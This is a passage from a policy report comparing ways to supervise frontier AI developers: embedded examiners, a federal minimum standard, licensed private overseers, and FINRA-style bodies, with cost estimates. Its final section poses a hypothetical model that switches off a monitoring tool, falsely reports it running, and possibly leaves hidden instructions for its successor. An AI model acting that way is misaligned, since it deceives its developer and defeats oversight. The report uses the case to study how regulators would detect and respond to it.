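- versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests, which show what it could do if someone defeated its safeguards
- a model's internal workings, which examiners would study on the company's premises
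- training data, if examiners suspect that someone has tampered with it

Examiners would need several of these at once, because a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to its actions, as Google's training accident showed.

Examiners would seldom need to read a developer's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets, but they might check how well the company guards them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that a foreign adversary could steal such a secret and use it to build extremely powerful models.

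Partly because of risks like this, Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This lets examiners consider how a company's models interact. A highly capable agent might lack dangerous knowledge of biology that a weaker model at the same company has, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. However, a company that found a much cheaper way to train models could drop below the threshold.

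### A federal minimum with a standing team

The advocacy group ARI proposed a more detailed design in August 2026. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for these frameworks and update the standards on a fixed schedule.

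Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only compliance. Some officials would test models, while a dedicated team based on the Federal Reserve's would examine the company's practices. ARI wants both because testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did not respond, while examiners can find that nobody ran the test.

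Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their research AI systems do. They would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the output that people check. If AI systems made 10,000 changes to a company's code and staff reviewed 500, the company would report a review rate of 5%, and an examiner could ask how it chose the 500. Developers would have to report any material change in automation within four business days.

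In an emergency, named senior officials could immediately halt training, internal use or a release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this procedure, the Commerce Department would have had to take its case against Anthropic's models to a judge by 15 June 2026 instead of negotiating in private.

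The government would accredit private independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would take on examinations in phases. At first the government would do all the examinations itself, because no healthy market in IVOs exists. Once a designated official certified that there was enough IVO capacity for a particular risk, each developer would also choose an IVO to examine it on that risk. In the last phase, the government would assign a second IVO to take over most of its compliance examinations. Officials would still do the rest, and only they would judge whether frameworks were adequate.

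Two parts of the plan could cause trouble. Under the first, new minimum standards could never leave the public with a smaller safety margin than before. This would stop the regulator from quietly weakening the standards, but nobody can measure the margin, so the regulator might struggle to remove a requirement that turned out to be useless. Under the second, development or deployment should stop until any dispute over a safeguard's adequacy is resolved. An examiner might then be able to delay a product by disagreeing with the company, without the evidence that an emergency order requires.

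### Licensed private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving most oversight to private bodies. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose one body, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. The certificate would protect the developer from tort suits (claims for compensation for wrongful acts) by people harmed when a customer misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own internal use of a model.

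Ball's scheme builds on "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law should provide ways to generate and apply rules as well as the rules themselves. The original version of regulatory markets required companies to choose a regulator. Ball makes this optional, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out and risk being sued.

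Developers might also choose the most lenient overseer. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked an overseer's licence, all of that overseer's clients would lose their legal protection. A careful developer would then avoid sharing an overseer with a reckless rival. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. If six developers used three overseers, one revocation could remove protection from a third of the industry, so the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence.

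### The developers' blueprints

Three developers published plans for federal legislation in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* emphasises what only the federal government can offer, such as classified intelligence and secure computing facilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the government's evaluator could not block a deployment and that most of what the plan needs has yet to be built.

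Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) followed eight days later and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that developers would also have to accept independent evaluation, maintain security programmes and publish regular risk reports. No such law was in place when the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models two days after the framework appeared.

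Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a private regulator that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The design is based partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as a problem. Google's plan may share the coverage gap in Ball's, since the company's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

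Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version of the idea that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC would oversee the body under that version.

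*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an oversight body, modelled on FINRA, that American frontier developers would have to join. Its staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the company meant to use them only internally. The body would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. If it failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its federal supervisor could write one instead.

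### What six teams would cost

Placing 15 to 20 examiners at each of six developers would take 90 to 120 people. The cost depends mostly on how many have to be AI engineers, for whom Thomas uses a benchmark of roughly $1 million a year. The table assumes $300,000 for everyone else, including overheads.

| Staff | 90 examiners | 120 examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at $300,000 | $27 million | $36 million |
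| One-third engineers at $1 million, the rest at $300,000 | $48 million | $64 million |
| Everyone at $1 million | $90 million | $120 million |

The middle row is the most realistic because a team also needs security specialists and people who can read board papers. Split among six developers, its cost is $8 million to $11 million each, or about 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. At $64 million, the examiners would cover their cost if they cut the yearly probability of a $10 billion accident by 0.64 percentage points.

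Hiring enough people would be harder than finding the money. Six teams would need about as many people as the entire technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the world's largest public testing bodies, which said in 2025 that it had more than 100. ARI's plan would need model testers as well as examiners. In 2024, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the body that became CAISI, about a fifth of the lower middle estimate.

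Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million and sees this as a main reason to use a private body. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, which might help even if salaries remained below what developers pay.

### Five tests

| | Ban without supervision | Federal minimum with examiners | Licensed private overseers | Industry body on Thomas's plan |
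|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted risks | Examiners can investigate anything. | Examiners must report imminent dangers that the standards omit. | Each overseer decides how widely to look. | Staff audit the whole life of a model. |
| Capture | Developers can offer examiners much higher pay. | Private verifiers' fees pass through a public fund. | Developers choose their overseer. | Industry has a minority of seats. |
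| Secrecy | Most information stays with the supervisor. | Frameworks are public, but research filings are mostly confidential. | Standards are public. | The supervisor must give reasons for the rules it makes. |
| Political control | The President can replace the agency's head. | The same applies, but courts review emergency orders. | A commission controls licences but has no broad power to make rules. | Only the board can remove its members. |
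| Security | One agency can reach every developer's secrets. | Private verifiers gain access later. | Several private bodies have access. | One private body has access to every member. |

ARI's five risk areas could become the kind of checklist that distracted bank examiners. Scheduled examinations in every area, plus quarterly filings, might leave little time for anything else. An agency could reserve a fifth of each team's hours, equivalent to three or four people, for subjects the examiners choose themselves. Ball expects competition among overseers to produce new monitoring methods, which might also reveal unlisted risks, but an annual audit would easily miss a danger that appeared and grew between visits.

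In ARI's plan, two examiners would often assess the same developer, and a marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review, which is a useful check on capture. Thomas relies partly on rivalry to guard against capture, since each developer wants regulators to scrutinise its competitors. That would help little if all the developers wanted a lower standard.

Under ARI's plan, the public could read every framework, the test results for released models and an annual report on automated research. But an official's judgement that a framework is adequate would rest partly on confidential examinations. Publishing the reasons for each such decision, with sensitive details removed, would let outsiders see whether the regulator treated developers alike.

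Thomas's board offers the most protection from a President who wants to reward or punish a developer, but that protection is incomplete because the federal supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new governors. A private regulator free of government control would also have legal problems, since courts do not let private rules bind companies without government approval. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which objects to the idea on constitutional grounds, notes that FINRA is formally a Delaware nonprofit but has the equivalent of an agency's judges.

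In ARI's plan, judges could stop an excessive emergency order, but the plan has no comparable check on examiners who do too little. A government that wanted weaker oversight could leave the minimum standards in place and cut the number of examiners, as the Federal Reserve planned to do in 2025. Anthropic's plan has a similar weakness, and a government could also misuse the plan's power to block releases. OpenAI's evaluator would be less tempting to misuse because it could not stop anything.

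All these designs create new ways for a spy or thief to reach a developer's secrets. Six full teams would add 90 to 120 people with sensitive access, and an agency that held every developer's filings would be an attractive target. Examiners can reduce the danger by inspecting models on company premises and never taking a copy of the weights, but the company may then be able to see what they are looking for. Splitting the work among private overseers would limit how much one breach could expose, but each overseer would need defences good enough to resist a foreign intelligence service.

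Thomas's plan creates another risk of leaks because developers would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. Those staff should not see examination files on their employers' rivals.

### AI tools for examiners

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope of fixing bank supervision, though he accepts that this is speculative. In his design, an agency would build its own model and give it banks' accounts, confidential examination files, banks' communications and outside assessments. The model would flag anomalies and possible weaknesses. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and report their proposed response, and the agency would record whether their superiors approved, changed or rejected it.

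This could weaken the checklist problem, because software can raise an unwelcome subject without risking a career, as an examiner might. The records might matter more than the software. Tarullo notes that a Federal Reserve model had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed up. Ignoring the warning would have been riskier for the official responsible if a named official had been required to explain that decision.

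AI developers produce far more logs than a team of 20 could read, so their examiners would need such tools even more. But if a tool raised 50 flags a week at one developer and each took half a day to check, the work would occupy five full-time examiners. There would also be fewer past failures for training the tool than bank supervisors have. Even in finance, S&P Global's *Closing the gap* finds that supervisors around the world lag behind the institutions they oversee in adopting AI.

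A harder problem is that the companies under examination make the best AI tools. If examiners used a developer's model to search that developer's logs, the model might share the faults they were looking for. The developer might also learn what the examiners had asked, or change the model in ways they could not detect. Using a competitor's model would avoid some of these problems but would expose the developer's secrets to another company's product unless the agency ran the model on its own computers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give the agency more control but might be less capable.

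An agency could reduce its dependence on any one developer's tools by running tools from two developers on the same logs and investigating where the results differed. It could also plant known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many each tool found. If a tool caught 45 of 50 planted cases, examiners would know roughly how much to trust it on similar problems, though not on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

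### One worrying result under three regimes

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write code for its next model. In a sample of 400 tasks, the safety team finds three in which the model switched off a monitoring tool and then reported that the tool was running. Nobody has been hurt, and the model still scores below the danger thresholds on the company's published tests.

Under fixed rules alone, such as a law like California's, the company first decides whether it has an incident to report. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring counts as an incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and managers conclude that three harmless cases do not. They mention the result in their next summary to the state, which may be almost three months away. The official who reads the summary has no breach to pursue, because the company has kept to its framework,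 and has no power to order more tests. The company keeps using the model throughout.

Under supervision alone, a safety researcher mentions the finding at a weekly meeting with examiners. The examiners repeat the test at the company's offices on 2,000 tasks, and the model interferes with monitoring in 14 of them, or 0.7%. The company's smaller sample was consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The model performs 10,000 tasks a day, so the examiners estimate that it interferes about 70 times daily. They tell the company to take the model off any work that involves monitoring tools.

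The company might agree that afternoon. Or its managers might reply that the change would delay the next model by a month and that a competitor's examiners allow the same practice. The chief executive might then call a cabinet secretary. If the agency's head turned the demand into a suggestion, the public would probably never find out.

A hybrid design adds to ARI's plan a duty to report any interference with monitoring within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm. The company has to report the three cases whatever its managers think of the risk, and the report prompts an examination that finds the same 14. This time the examiners have a text to cite, because federal standards require the company's framework to cover loss of control, including in internal use. If the framework commits the company to withdrawing a model that undermines monitoring, refusing to do so is a breach, and the regulator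 can impose a penalty. If the framework does not address withdrawal, the regulator can find it inadequate.

An emergency order would be less certain to succeed. A judge might not accept 14 harmless cases as substantial evidence of imminent severe harm, and the order would then end. The hybrid would work better with an ordinary power, which bank regulators already have, to order a specific correction by a set date, subject to appeal.

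The reporting duty also covers only behaviour its drafters foresaw. If the model had left hidden instructions for its successor instead of switching off a monitor, the company might not have had to report it, and officials would have depended on the researcher who spoke up at the weekly meeting.
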